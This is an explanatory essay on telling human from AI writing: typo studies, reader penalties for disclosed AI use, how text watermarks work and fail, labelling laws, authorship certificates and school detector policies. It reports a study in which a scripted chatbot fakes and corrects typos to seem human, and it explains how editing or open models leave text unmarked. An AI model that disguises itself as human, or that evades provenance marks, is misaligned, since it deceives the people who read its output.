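Cover letters have already lost much of their value as a signal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com, a site for freelance jobs. Before chat models were available, letters that took more effort sent employers a stronger signal. Letters written later with the site's own AI tool sent a stronger signal on average, but among them, those that took more effort sent a weaker one. CNN's *AI hiring is here. It’s making companies — and job seekers — miserable* reports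 that employers began to rely less on the letters, which made it harder to pick out qualified applicants. Typos would probably lose their value faster, since adding one takes even less work than generating a letter.

Shared knowledge and a long correspondence are harder for a stranger to fake, because an imitator would need the old emails and would have to match their style and facts. Neither protects much against someone close to the supposed sender. Jamie Starbuck, for example, presumably knew a lot about the wife he impersonated. A friend can also put the story of the boiler into a prompt and have a model write the email. The story is then evidence that the friend remembered it, but not that they chose the words.

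### What readers assume about a clean message

Zhu and Molnar tested whether people suspect AI in ordinary messages. In November 2024, they asked 647 American adults to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. It was a thank-you message from a friend, an application for a job as a nanny, a cover letter from a data analyst or feedback from a colleague. ChatGPT wrote all four emails, each about 230 words long, and the researchers edited them only slightly. They gave some participants no information about how Alex wrote the email, and told the others that Alex wrote every word, that a chatbot wrote all of it, or that it could be either. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence. In the table, 0 is the average across the experiment.

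| What participants learned about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Participants who learned nothing about the email's origin thought as well of Alex as those who believed Alex had written it. The difference between 0.43 and 0.39 is well within what chance would produce. A polished email straight from ChatGPT didn't make readers suspicious enough to think less of Alex, so there was no harm that adding a typo could have undone.

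The participants who knew it could be either were somewhat more critical. Zhu and Molnar assume that such a reader's impression is a mixture of the other two:

impression = (1 − *p*) × 0.39 + *p* × (−0.94)

Here *p* is the probability the reader gives to AI. An impression of 0.13 implies a *p* of about 19%, and for the cover letter alone *p* was 14%. Zhu and Molnar find this strikingly low, because 46% of the participants had used AI for a message in the previous two weeks. But someone who used AI once in that time may have written dozens of other messages unaided, so 19% could be a reasonable guess for a random message.

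By the same figures, a typo that fully convinced a doubtful reader that a person wrote the text would raise the reader's impression of the writer from 0.13 to 0.39. That gain of 0.26 is a rough upper limit, and it is a fifth of the gap between impressions of a known human writer and a known AI user. A real typo would convince only some readers, and others would think less of the writer for it.

The researchers repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 people and other kinds of message, including a dating profile and a text apologising for a cancelled dinner. The results were the same (Dolan, 2026, *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*). People who often used AI for their own messages were no more likely to suspect it in others'.

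Both experiments used imaginary messages with nothing at stake, and readers may have grown more suspicious since mid-2025. Teachers and recruiters may also be warier than the general public. Molnar told Dolan that the next step is to test whether high-stakes situations such as grading and hiring make people more vigilant. So a student can't assume that a lecturer will be as trusting as these participants.

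### The penalty for known AI use

People have reason to fear being taken for an AI user. The gap between the "every word" and "chatbot" groups was 1.69 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. In the second experiment, participants' ratings of the sender's mental effort and of how accurately the message reflected the sender's feelings fully accounted for the penalty.

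In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2026), Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues examined whether the penalty depends on how much of a text the AI wrote. They had 261 people in Japan rate the writers of various texts, then told them that AI had generated or edited between 0% and 100% of the sentences and asked them to rate the writers again. In fact, GPT-4o had written all the texts. The larger the stated share, the more the ratings of the writers' trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability fell. Trust fell most for letters to friends and other social messages. One participant doubted the sincerity of an apology letter after being told that AI had supplied just 10% of it.

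Readers who knew more about AI tended to be more tolerant. Readers also made many favourable comments about small amounts of help, especially when they thought the author had stayed in control. Each person rated the same text twice, with news about AI in between, so some may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it.

That objection doesn't apply to *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, 2026), because each of its 547 participants rated only one text. Each read a work email or a social media post about remote work, and was told that the sender had written it alone, that the sender had written it with AI help, or that AI had written it. Participants who were told that AI was involved rated the text as less trustworthy and less authentic. Participants also thought it important for people to disclose AI use, although they penalised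 those who did. Writers therefore have an incentive to keep quiet about using AI, and perhaps to disguise it.

### Whether a typo makes the writer seem human

The most direct test of typos used live customer-service chats. Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch (2024), in *Imperfectly Human*, built a scripted chatbot called Angela that asked people questions about themselves. For some participants, Angela typed "helo", corrected it with "*help", and also made and corrected a second typo. Others saw the same two typos without corrections, or no typos. The 518 participants then rated how human Angela seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

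Angela, the agent, seemed more human when it corrected its typos, scoring 4.07, compared with 3.50 when it left them uncorrected and 3.45 when it made none. The difference between the last two scores could easily be chance, so typos alone didn't make Angela seem more human. Bluvstein and colleagues suggest that a correction shows someone paying attention and caring what others think. Many participants also failed to notice the typos. Of the 173 who saw uncorrected ones, 66 couldn't say afterwards what they were.

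Corrections helped human agents too. When research assistants ran the chats themselves, they scored 4.31 if they made and corrected two typos and 3.58 if they made none. But a correction doesn't prove the writer is human either, because Angela was a program following a script.

No published experiment appears to have added typos to one copy of an email, essay or cover letter and asked readers whether a person wrote it. In a similar study, *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed 153 people short answers to moral dilemmas and other questions, written by people and by two GPT-3.5 models, and asked who had written each one. Typos were among the features that predicted readers' guesses. Readers were also more likely to agree with answers they thought a person had written. But the researchers didn't add or remove typos, so readers may have been reacting to something else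 in the answers that contained them. The models are also very old.

Another experiment, *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), tested whether the threat of detection changes how people write. Twenty-one people wrote opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot's help. Twelve saw a warning that an AI detector would analyse their text, and nine didn't. Tabach then showed 251 judges pairs of texts, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and asked which was "written by a human". The judges chose the warned writer's text in 54% of 1,999 comparisons.

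Tabach calculates that guessing would produce such a lopsided result only about once in 4,000 tries. This calculation treats the judgments as independent, but they concerned only 41 texts. If judges saw each of the warned writers' texts about equally often, three texts that they picked 90% of the time could account for the whole difference. The warning also had little visible effect on the writing. Both groups mostly pasted in the chatbot's text, and Tabach found no difference between them in sentence structure, variety of vocabulary or use of pronouns. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a warning makes people's texts seem more human, and it provides no evidence that typos have that effect.

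Software gives even less reason to add typos, since they made little difference to most of the detectors that Shill and Nandi tested.

### What a typo costs

Recruiters have long marked applicants down for mistakes. For *Costly mistakes* (2023), Sterkens, Caers and colleagues gave 445 recruiters fictional applications to assess. A CV full of spelling mistakes lowered the chance of an interview by 18.5 percentage points compared with one that had none, and a CV with fewer mistakes lowered it by 7.3 points. About half of the penalty came from what recruiters inferred about the applicants, including that they were less conscientious and had weaker interpersonal skills. Penalties also seem to add up in short online texts, where *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties* (2022) found that each further spelling mistake lowers a text's perceived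 trustworthiness by about the same amount.

These studies describe readers before the recent change in attitudes, while BCG's survey suggests that many employers now feel differently. An applicant rarely knows which kind of reader will open the application, but can work out how much would have to be at stake. If a share *s* of readers respond well to a few typos, adding them pays off only when

*s* × gain with those readers > (1 − *s*) × loss with the others

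Suppose 20% of readers respond well to typos, and the rest react like the recruiters in Sterkens and colleagues' study, where typos lowered the chance of an interview by 7.3 percentage points. The typos would have to raise the chance of an interview with the 20% by more than 29 points (0.8 × 7.3 ÷ 0.2) to improve the applicant's overall chance. If BCG's 69% is accurate and those employers act on their stated preference, a gain of just over 3 points would be enough. Nobody has measured the gain, and the survey is weak evidence for taking the risk with a job the applicant wants.

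Mistakes also harm some writers more than others. Business Insider's *Sending a perfectly-written email?* (2026) calls typos "the new status symbol", a sign that the sender is powerful. Powerful people have always been able to send sloppy emails because the recipients need something from them. In *Typos*, an article on the trend, an adviser named Gallo says that a junior employee who writes to a director in the same way may seem disrespectful, and that readers judge people from underestimated groups more harshly for mistakes.

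Writers with dyslexia and people writing in a second language have the most to lose if readers start to distrust clean prose. They may use a spellchecker or chat model because readers have held their mistakes against them. Using these tools would then bring suspicion, but without them these writers would still be judged for their mistakes. A native speaker can add one harmless typo to a fluent letter, but a learner who leaves the mistakes in can't choose how many there are or how they look.

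If leaving typos in became common, everyone else would also be under pressure to write worse. Once readers expect typos from a human, people who proofread look suspicious, and imitators will add typos too. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) warns of a similar escalation in warmth, in which people have to write ever more affectionately to make the same impression because AI has made affectionate words easy to produce.

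### The better choice

The evidence favours correcting mistakes in anything addressed to a stranger, an employer or an examiner. Typos are documented to count against the writer with such readers, and there is no evidence that they help. Mistakes hardly matter with friends, and a writer who notices an ordinary slip after sending a chat message can correct it in the next one, which may make a slightly better impression than perfect typing.

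Announcing "I wrote this without AI" isn't clearly better than leaving mistakes in. Some of Nakano and colleagues' participants thought better of an author on learning that a text contained no AI writing, but they heard this from the researchers. Any author can make the same claim, and it could prompt a reader who hadn't thought about AI to start wondering. Zhu and Molnar's participants became more critical when somebody raised the possibility of AI use. A student who expects a dispute does better to keep drafts to show anyone who asks.

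Someone who did use AI also has little honest reason to leave in a typo, because using it to hide the help is active deception. If the rules or the reader's expectations call for disclosure, it helps to say exactly what the AI did. Zhu and Molnar cite an experiment on apologies in which readers were less put off when the writer had used AI only to translate or correct grammar. A second-language writer can therefore say that they wrote the letter in Portuguese and had a model translate it, which also explains the clean English.

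Writers should spend their effort on a text's content rather than on disguising it. In the Dutch study of cover letters, recruiters cared most about clear writing and the applicant's own motivation, and ChatGPT hardly improved either. An applicant to a veterinary practice could describe the week they spent bottle-feeding a neighbour's lambs and what made them want to do it again. That wouldn't prove who wrote the sentence, but the employer would learn something about the applicant, which they wouldn't from a misspelling such as "recieve".

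## Marking text at its source

A typo is a by-product of writing, so an examiner has to work out afterwards what caused it. The alternative is to record where a text comes from while it is being written. AI companies can build a mark into the text their models produce, and authors can attach a certificate or a signed record to their own work. The marks on AI text use better technology and are required by law in the European Union, whereas most certificates and records for human writing rely on the author to tell the truth.

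### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's maker builds into its output so that the output can later be recognised. One example is Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues presented in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). It adds the watermark as the model generates text, by influencing the choice among words that are about equally likely (Axios, *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024).

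A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a separate program then draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. SynthID-Text changes the draw. In a simplified form, it works like this:

1. The program combines a secret key with the last few words of the text and uses the result to give each possible next word a 0 or a 1. To anyone without the key, these numbers look like coin flips.
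2. It draws two words according to the model's probabilities.
3. It keeps the word with the 1. If both have the same number, it picks either at random.
4. Later, a checker with the key works out the numbers again for every word in a text and counts the 1s.

Suppose the text so far is "The evening was", and the model gives "cold" a probability of 50%, "quiet" 30% and "long" 20%. The key gives "quiet" a score of 1 and the others 0. The watermark chooses "quiet" if it comes up in either of two draws, which raises its probability from 30% to 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%. After other words, the key will give higher scores to "cold" or "long" instead, so no word becomes more common overall and a reader won't notice the watermark.

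Text without the watermark should score a 1 on about half its words. In marked text, the share depends on how often the two draws differ. If both draws are the same word, it has a 1 half the time. If they differ, at least one of them has a 1 three-quarters of the time. So if *d* is the chance that the two draws differ,

share of 1s = 1/2 + *d*/4

For "The evening was", *d* is 1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.62, and the average share is about 66%.

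The real system runs many rounds of this contest for each word, so the same text provides more evidence. It also has two modes, according to a summary by Nature Asia. One makes the mark stronger but slightly lowers the quality of the text, and the other preserves quality. The researchers tested the second mode on about 20 million responses from live chats with Google's Gemini and found no sign that it made the answers worse.

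### Why some texts carry little of it

The watermark depends on the model having more than one plausible next word. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 99%. The two draws then differ only about 2% of the time, and the share of 1s is 50.5%, almost the same as in unmarked text. A list of dates or a standard definition therefore carries much less of the mark than a story of the same length.

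Short texts give the checker too few words to count. The table uses the simplified method and assumes that 60% of the words in marked text have a 1. The last column gives the chance that an unmarked text would score at least as high by luck.

| Text | Expected number of 1s | Chance of this score without a watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 30 | 10% |
| 200 words | 120 | 0.3% |
| 800 words | 480 | About 1 in 100 million |
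| 200 words, half of them no longer marked after editing | 110 | 9% |

A score that would be convincing for an essay is almost useless for a two-sentence email. Editing also weakens the evidence, because a person who replaces a word chooses the new one without the key. A student who thoroughly reworks a marked draft may therefore hand in an essay with no detectable mark, even without meaning to hide anything.

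Models that anyone can download are a bigger gap. The program that picks the words adds the watermark, which isn't necessarily built into the model, so people who run an open model on their own computers can use a program that doesn't add one. Companies also use different keys and methods, so a checker for Gemini's watermark won't recognise another company's.

A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence of a human author. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of model-written essays come from systems that watermark their text, and that a checker finds the mark in 90% of those. It then reports a mark in 45% of all model-written essays and none in the other 55%. Suppose it also wrongly reports a mark in 1 human essay in 1,000. A reported mark is then 450 times as likely for a model-written essay as for a human one (45 ÷ 0.1), but a missing mark is only 1.8 times as likely for a human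 essay as for a model-written one (99.9 ÷ 55). If models wrote 1 in 5 of the essays, a missing mark lowers the chance that a model wrote a given essay from 20% to 12%.

A detected mark shows that a particular company's system produced many of the words. It doesn't show who supplied the ideas, or whether the student asked the system to write the whole essay or to rewrite their own.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

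Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that offer AI systems under their own name, to mark the output in a form that software can read and to make it possible to detect the mark. It also requires deployers, the organisations and professionals who use the systems, to visibly label certain published texts.

Both duties began on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before, and providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking, as Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* sets out. The labelling duty had no such delay. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The last deadline passed only days ago, so it is too early to know how many companies have complied.

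The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Under the guidelines, marks must survive ordinary changes and deliberate attacks as far as technically feasible.

The guidelines do not require a mark on very short outputs, such as single words and captions, or on computer code. They also exempt spellchecking, grammar correction, minor polishing and translation, as long as the substance and style stay the same. A summary does need a mark, as does a rewrite that changes the style, structure and meaning. A learner who has a system correct the use of "a" and "the" in a letter may therefore receive unmarked text, although the provider is still free to mark it.

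Open-source systems are not exempt from Article 50. But a developer who releases only a model, without a finished application, doesn't have to mark anything. The Commission only encourages these developers to build marking in. The Act covers foreign companies that offer their systems in the EU, but it doesn't prevent them from offering an unmarked version elsewhere.

The guidelines give "students using AI to write their homework" as an example of personal use, which the deployer's labelling duty doesn't cover. A student therefore breaks no EU law by leaving off a label. The provider must still mark the text, so the essay should contain a watermark if it is long enough. The mark shouldn't identify the student, because the Commission says providers shouldn't process information about the person who created the content in order to mark it.

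### The code of practice

On 10 June 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). According to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, most content under the code needs at least two kinds of mark, typically a watermark and signed metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the content. Free-form text needs only one because it can't carry metadata, so copying a paragraph from a chat window into an essay transfers only the words.

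The code requires a watermark only in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Most discussion posts of a few sentences, and many emails, are shorter than that. For longer text, the law sets no threshold for how much of the mark must survive, and a 160-word answer full of facts may satisfy the code and still be hard to check.

Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks, in principle free of charge. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users a reasonable fee if detection is expensive to run. For now, a teacher checking an essay may have to try one company's checker after another. By 2 February 2027, companies that have signed the code must make their watermark checkers work together, for example by running a shared checker or supporting a standard way to send a text to the right checker.

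### The exception for reviewed text

The deployer's duty to label text covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or the environment. Private letters and a company's internal documents don't count as published, and the guidelines list AI-generated fantasy novels as outside the duty. So a publisher could sell an entirely AI-written horror novel in the EU without labelling its text under Article 50.

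Even a news article needs no label if somebody is legally responsible for publishing it and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar or having a second AI system do the review isn't enough. The exception no longer applies if someone uses AI to change the substance after the editor has approved the text.

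For example, a newspaper may publish an AI-generated summary about a town council without a label once its editor has checked it properly, but a website that posts the same summary unread must label it. A label is therefore more a sign that nobody took responsibility for checking the text than a sign of who wrote it, and an unlabelled article may well come from a model. Outsiders would also find it hard to verify that a review took place. The code asks publishers to name the person responsible and document their review procedures, but Freshfields notes that they needn't keep a record for each text.

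### China and California

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. For text, the visible label is a notice or symbol at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn readers when they find it. Users must declare any AI-generated content they post. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them.

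A visible notice is easy to understand, but anyone can copy the text without it, and copying the text also leaves the file's metadata behind. The Chinese rules also let a provider supply text without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months. So an unlabelled text from China isn't reliable evidence of a human author either.

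California's AI Transparency Act, which the state passed in 2024 as Senate Bill 942, requires providers with more than a million monthly users to mark AI-generated images, video and audio and to offer a free tool for detecting them. These requirements don't cover text, so a school in Los Angeles can't rely on the law to identify an essay written by a chat model. A 2025 amendment moved the law's start date from January to August 2026.

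### The Human Authored certificate

Some authors label their books as human-written where nobody is required to label AI-written ones. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched its Human Authored certificate for members in January 2025 and opened it to other authors in March 2026. By then, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*.

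The Authors Guild's Human Authored scheme relies on authors to vouch for their own text. According to the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, every author must prove their identity and sign an agreement for each title, promising that it contains no more than a trivial amount of AI-generated text. Non-members pay $10 per title. Each book gets a number that readers can look up in a public database. Authors may accept a spellchecker's corrections but may not have AI rewrite whole sentences. Using AI to develop characters or plot is against the spirit of the scheme, even if the book contains no AI-generated text.

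The Guild verifies the author's identity but does not check the text. Its chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, acknowledged this in Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Opens Human Authored Certification to All U.S. Authors and Publishers* (2026), explaining that no reliable detection method exists. An author who lies breaks the agreement, infringes the Guild's trademark, and may be liable for consumer fraud. According to Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?*, the author must also stop using the mark and, if the Guild asks, notify distributors and customers.

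The publishing journalist Jane Friedman argues in *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification* that a certificate without independent verification isn't meaningful. She worries less about scammers than about established authors who aren't honest about their AI use or think their use is acceptable. Rasenberger replied that most authors are honest, and that few would risk liability of hundreds of thousands of dollars for a seal they don't need. The Guild adds that publishers already rely on an author's signed promise that a book is original.

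A penalty that falls only on liars is a better deterrent than the fee, which honest authors pay too. But it works only if

value of the seal to a liar < chance of being proved wrong × penalty

If the penalty is $200,000 and the chance of proof is 1 in 100, the expected cost of a false promise is $2,000, probably more than the seal would earn most authors. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected cost is $20. The Guild's own view of detectors suggests that the chance is low, because the Guild would need other evidence, such as a chatbot's reply left in the text by accident. The promise also can't protect readers from an author who is honestly mistaken. If Mia Ballard's account of *Shy Girl* is right, an author in her position could have signed before learning what the editor had done.

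Writer Beware, a site that warns authors about bad deals, objects that such seals are inherently deceptive, because most readers will assume that somebody has tested the book. The Guild publishes its rules, so a reader who looks them up won't be misled, but few people research a logo on a back cover. The seal also hasn't been shown to help sales, and Friedman knows of no study finding that readers value certified books more.

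A book without the seal shouldn't raise suspicion. Most authors have never applied for one, and those who wrote their books decades ago had no reason to.

### Comparable schemes

The Society of Authors in the UK launched its own Human Authored label in March 2026, in partnership with the Guild. The label is free, according to the Australian Society of Authors' *The latest AI developments* (2026). Authors sign a declaration and appear in a searchable database. Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* reports that they may use AI for spelling, brainstorming and research. As in the American scheme, readers rely on the author's word.

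Books By People, a British company, certifies books through their publishers. Publishers Weekly (2025) describes its method as a mix of human evaluation, text analysis and a review of the publisher's editorial process. For each title, the company says it briefly reviews accounts of how the book was created, the manuscript's history and "signature analysis". An outside organisation vouches for the book and looks at evidence of the writing process, which is more than either authors' society does. However, publishers pay the company that certifies them, and it doesn't publish an error rate on its website. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/028* (2026) lists its logo as a certification mark, a type of trademark whose owner sets conditions for using it. The company could presumably withdraw the logo from a book that broke them.

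Verify My Writing runs a manuscript through Pangram and offers a "Certified Human Written" seal if it scores 95 or more out of 100. According to Writer Beware, the scan costs up to $90 and the certificates cost $10. This at least tests the text, but the seal only shows that Pangram gave a clean result, which is much weaker evidence of human writing than a flag is of AI writing.

Smaller schemes can require little for a "human-authored" label. Authortegrity planned to certify any book if a person had created at least half of it, but has since put its app on hold. The Authenticity Initiative charges authors $50 a year for a seal based on a pledge. Its founder told Writer Beware that it checks authors' presence on social media and bookselling sites. The scheme withdraws the seal from anyone who knowingly breaks the pledge and bans their pen name.

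### A real person and a human text

Several of these schemes check identity, which is easily confused with authorship. The Guild uses a company called Veriff to confirm that non-members are who they say they are. This can show that Maria Lopez is a real person and that the account is hers, but not that she wrote the novel she uploads, because she could have pasted in a model's text. The same limit applies to any system that proves a living person is behind an account, whether it uses a passport, a face scan or a puzzle that is hard for software.

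Proof of identity is still useful for a certificate, because the Guild then knows whom to sue if the author's promise is false. It also makes it harder for one person to register hundreds of generated books under invented names, especially as the Guild limits how many titles an author can certify each year. Lying becomes riskier, but the author's promise is still the only evidence that a person wrote the text.

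### Signed records of the writing process

A signed record uses evidence collected while the person writes. In a comment on Friedman's article, the maker of WritersLogic says that every writer they spoke to expected to rely on drafts to prove authorship, but that people can fake revisions too. Their software therefore records patterns in the writing process and stores a hash instead of the content.

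A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a text. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody can recover the text from it. In a typical design, the software adds an entry to a log every few minutes with the time, a hash of the current draft and a hash of the previous entry. It then signs the entry with a secret cryptographic key. If a student later inserted a paragraph into Monday's draft, that draft's hash would no longer match, and neither would the entries that followed.

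The software signs the log, so anyone with the matching public key can check that it hasn't changed since it was made. But a signed log can still be misleading. If a student copied an essay from a phone, the log would accurately record the typing, and an examiner would still have to judge from the pauses and revisions whether the student was composing or transcribing. A false record also carries no automatic penalty, and any consequences for the student depend on the rules they agreed to.

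An outside service that stamps each hash with the time provides better evidence of when a draft was signed than the writer's own computer, whose clock can be wrong or altered. The service doesn't need to see the draft, which removes one of the Commonwealth Foundation's objections to uploading unpublished stories. Even a single stamp could help in a dispute like the one over *Shy Girl*, by proving that a manuscript the author produces now existed before the editor worked on it.

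Common standards for such records are more advanced for images than for text. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity develops standards for recording how people made images and videos, and the maker of WritersLogic is working with it so that the coalition's records can also refer to evidence about text.

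## Setting a rule for a school, publisher or employer

Most texts still carry no reliable mark of their origin, so a school, publisher or employer needs a rule that works without one. Whoever drafts it should first decide what the rule has to protect, because some aims don't require proof of who wrote a text.

### What the rule should protect

A school usually wants to protect both learning and the meaning of its grades. Bauckham (2026), who heads England's exam regulator, Ofqual, gives both reasons for stricter checks on coursework in *Letter to Exam Board CEOs from Sir Ian Bauckham March 2026*. A student who hands in an AI-written essay misses the learning the task should have provided, and the mark no longer fully reflects the student's own work. These aims call for different amounts of proof. If a practice essay doesn't count towards a grade, a teacher who suspects AI use can talk to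 the student about it. Universities and employers rely on final grades, so the school needs good evidence of who did the work that counts towards them.

A publisher mainly wants honest attribution, since readers who buy a novel expect the named author to have written it. It can ask the author for a signed promise and for dated manuscripts to support it in a dispute. An employer may want cover letters to show effort, but chat models have made them a poor sign of it. A short supervised work sample would test an applicant's ability more directly. For a product manual, accuracy matters most, and requiring somebody to check every fact protects it whoever wrote the text.

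The rule also has to define what help is forbidden. At California Polytechnic State University, instructors must state an AI policy for each course. If an instructor gives no direction, the default in Cal Poly's *Rationales for Updates to Academic Integrity Policy* is to treat help from AI like help from another person. This default is easy to apply, because most students already know that a friend may point out a typo but may not write a paragraph for them.

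### Six possible policies

Curtin University in Australia switched off Turnitin's AI detection on 1 January 2026 and doesn't permit other detection software, according to its *GenAI Guidance for Curtin Educators in 2026* (2026). The university also advises staff not to forbid AI in unsupervised work, on the principle "Only set rules you can realistically enforce". Staff still review all work for academic integrity, according to its *GenAI use at Curtin*.

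Washington State University (WSU) cancelled the same detector in February 2026, and AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) describes a wider move away from such software. Davis's memo to WSU's instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (2026), cites false positives and the distress they cause. From 2023 to 2025, a third of the hearing board's AI cases ended without a finding against the student because the only evidence was a detector's result. But WSU already prohibited cases that relied on a detector alone, so this figure supports enforcing that rule more than it supports cancelling the software.

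Privacy is another reason to drop a detection company. The University of Southampton won't renew its Turnitin contract after the 2026–27 academic year because of proposed changes that would have let the company train AI on students' work, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students' work to train AI* (2026). Turnitin denies the accusations.

Other institutions let staff open an inquiry because of a detector result, but not decide it on that result alone. Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) advises exam boards to use such tools "as sources of evidence rather than as sole determinants". The Daily Record (2026) reports that several Maryland universities have similar guidelines, but that these often leave teaching staff to judge how much evidence is enough. The same essay could therefore lead to a finding of misconduct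 in one course and not in another. Staff can also easily satisfy a rule against relying only on a detector by adding one weak piece of evidence. The rule works better with a list of acceptable evidence, like the one in an English school's *Malpractice Policy*, which covers drafts, logs, interviews, comparison with known work and repeating the task under supervision.

A school could also require revision records. Curtin says only that educators may encourage students to use Grammarly Authorship or Turnitin Clarity. A requirement would give honest students something to show in a dispute, but it would also collect a lot of private data and cause trouble for anyone who drafts by hand or by dictation. A milder option would be to tell students to keep their drafts, in whatever form, and produce them only if somebody raises a concern.

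Supervision gives the school the most direct evidence of who did the work. The University of Sydney's *The Sydney Assessment Framework* classes every task as either "secure", with in-person supervision, or "open", in which staff can't ban or restrict AI. In its guidance, the university calls unsupervised tasks that forbid AI "invalid" because nobody can reliably prevent or detect AI use.

Supervision takes a lot of resources, though. Sydney received more than 2.2 million assessment submissions in 2024, and supervisors now have to control smart glasses, rings and earpieces as well as phones. The university therefore plans secure tasks at key points in a degree rather than in every course. Supervision can also change what a task measures. Ofqual points out that students working without internet access can't show the full range of their research skills.

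Essays written over several weeks would be the main loss. They make up 20% of English and history A levels in England, and Ofqual's head, Bauckham, has not ruled out scrapping them (Booth, 2026, *Scrapping essays over AI fears 'never off the table', says Ofqual boss*). Scotland's exam body, the SQA, considers coursework particularly vulnerable to AI misuse, but its *International approaches to writing assessment in the age of AI* also cites the value of extended writing for assessing creativity and critical thinking.

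Disclosure rules require writers to say how they used AI. The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents UK exam boards, requires students to reference any AI content where a qualification allows AI tools. That content earns no marks, and JCQ's *AI information sheet for teachers* classes not referencing it as malpractice. The rule protects honest attribution with little burden, but students who disclose AI content are certain to lose marks, while those who don't lose them only if caught. Disclosure is more likely to work where permitted uses carry no penalty.

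The remaining option is to judge the text regardless of who wrote it. Robert Morris University in Pennsylvania has a policy for staff and students, "Human first, Human last", that requires people to validate, filter or approve AI output (RMU, 2026). Such a rule suits a company that needs a correct manual or a university office that needs a clear web page. It doesn't suit a degree, because an excellent essay of unknown origin doesn't show what the student can do.

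### False accusations in one term

A school that uses a detector can estimate how many honest students it will flag:

honest writers flagged = essays × (1 − share written by a model) × false-positive rate

Suppose a university receives 20,000 essays in a term and models wrote 15% of them, leaving 17,000 honest essays. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 170 of the honest essays, and one with a rate of 0.1% would flag 17. The table also assumes that the detector catches 90% of the 3,000 model-written essays, and that a second check then concludes that a model wrote the essays of 10% of the honest writers it examines and 80% of the others. All these figures are invented.

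| | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Honest essays flagged | 170 | 17 |
| Model-written essays flagged | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Honest share of flagged essays | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| Honest writers still suspected after the second check | 17 | About 2 |
| Model-written essays still suspected after the second check | 2,160 | 2,160 |

The second check clears nine in ten of the wrongly flagged students, but it also clears 540 people who handed in a model's essay. This result holds only if the check's errors are independent of the detector's. If the second check were another detector that wrongly flagged 60% of the same students' honest essays, 102 of the 170 students would still be under suspicion. Having the student repeat the work is a more independent check. Oklahoma State University's *AI Misuse* advises talking to the student first and, if the suspicion remains, asking them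 to redo the assignment in a monitored setting or take an oral exam.

Such checks take 1,435 hours of staff time if staff spend half an hour with the writer of each of the 2,870 flagged essays. A better detector hardly reduces this, because most of the flagged essays came from a model. A university that can't spare those hours will be tempted to skip the second check, and would do better to supervise fewer, more important tasks.

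Davis makes a similar estimate for WSU, where Turnitin analysed 148,547 pieces of work in autumn 2024. He multiplies that total by 1% and gets about 1,485 false flags. But a false-positive rate applies only to human writing, so if models wrote 15% of the work, the number would be about 1,263, which is still large.

The risk to one student also grows over a degree. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays, a student who writes 40 essays has a 33% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 4%. These figures assume that errors are random. If the detector reacts to a student's habitual style, a few students may face repeated accusations while most face none.

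The rate at which a detector flags human writing can change when a company updates its software. Shill and Nandi ran the open detector Fast-DetectGPT with two sets of underlying language models. The more capable set was better at separating ordinary human and machine texts, but it flagged 99.9% of human documents containing hidden character changes, while the weaker set flagged 2%. A school should therefore test a detector again after every update, using text prepared the way its students submit it.

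A school or vendor can also lower the false-positive rate by ignoring weak results. Turnitin hides AI scores below 20%, according to *AI Detection and Accountability* (2026), so it misses some lightly edited AI text.

### Four safeguards

Davalos and Zhang propose four conditions for using records of the writing process, and they suit detectors equally well:

1. Tell people in advance, in plain language, what the software logs.
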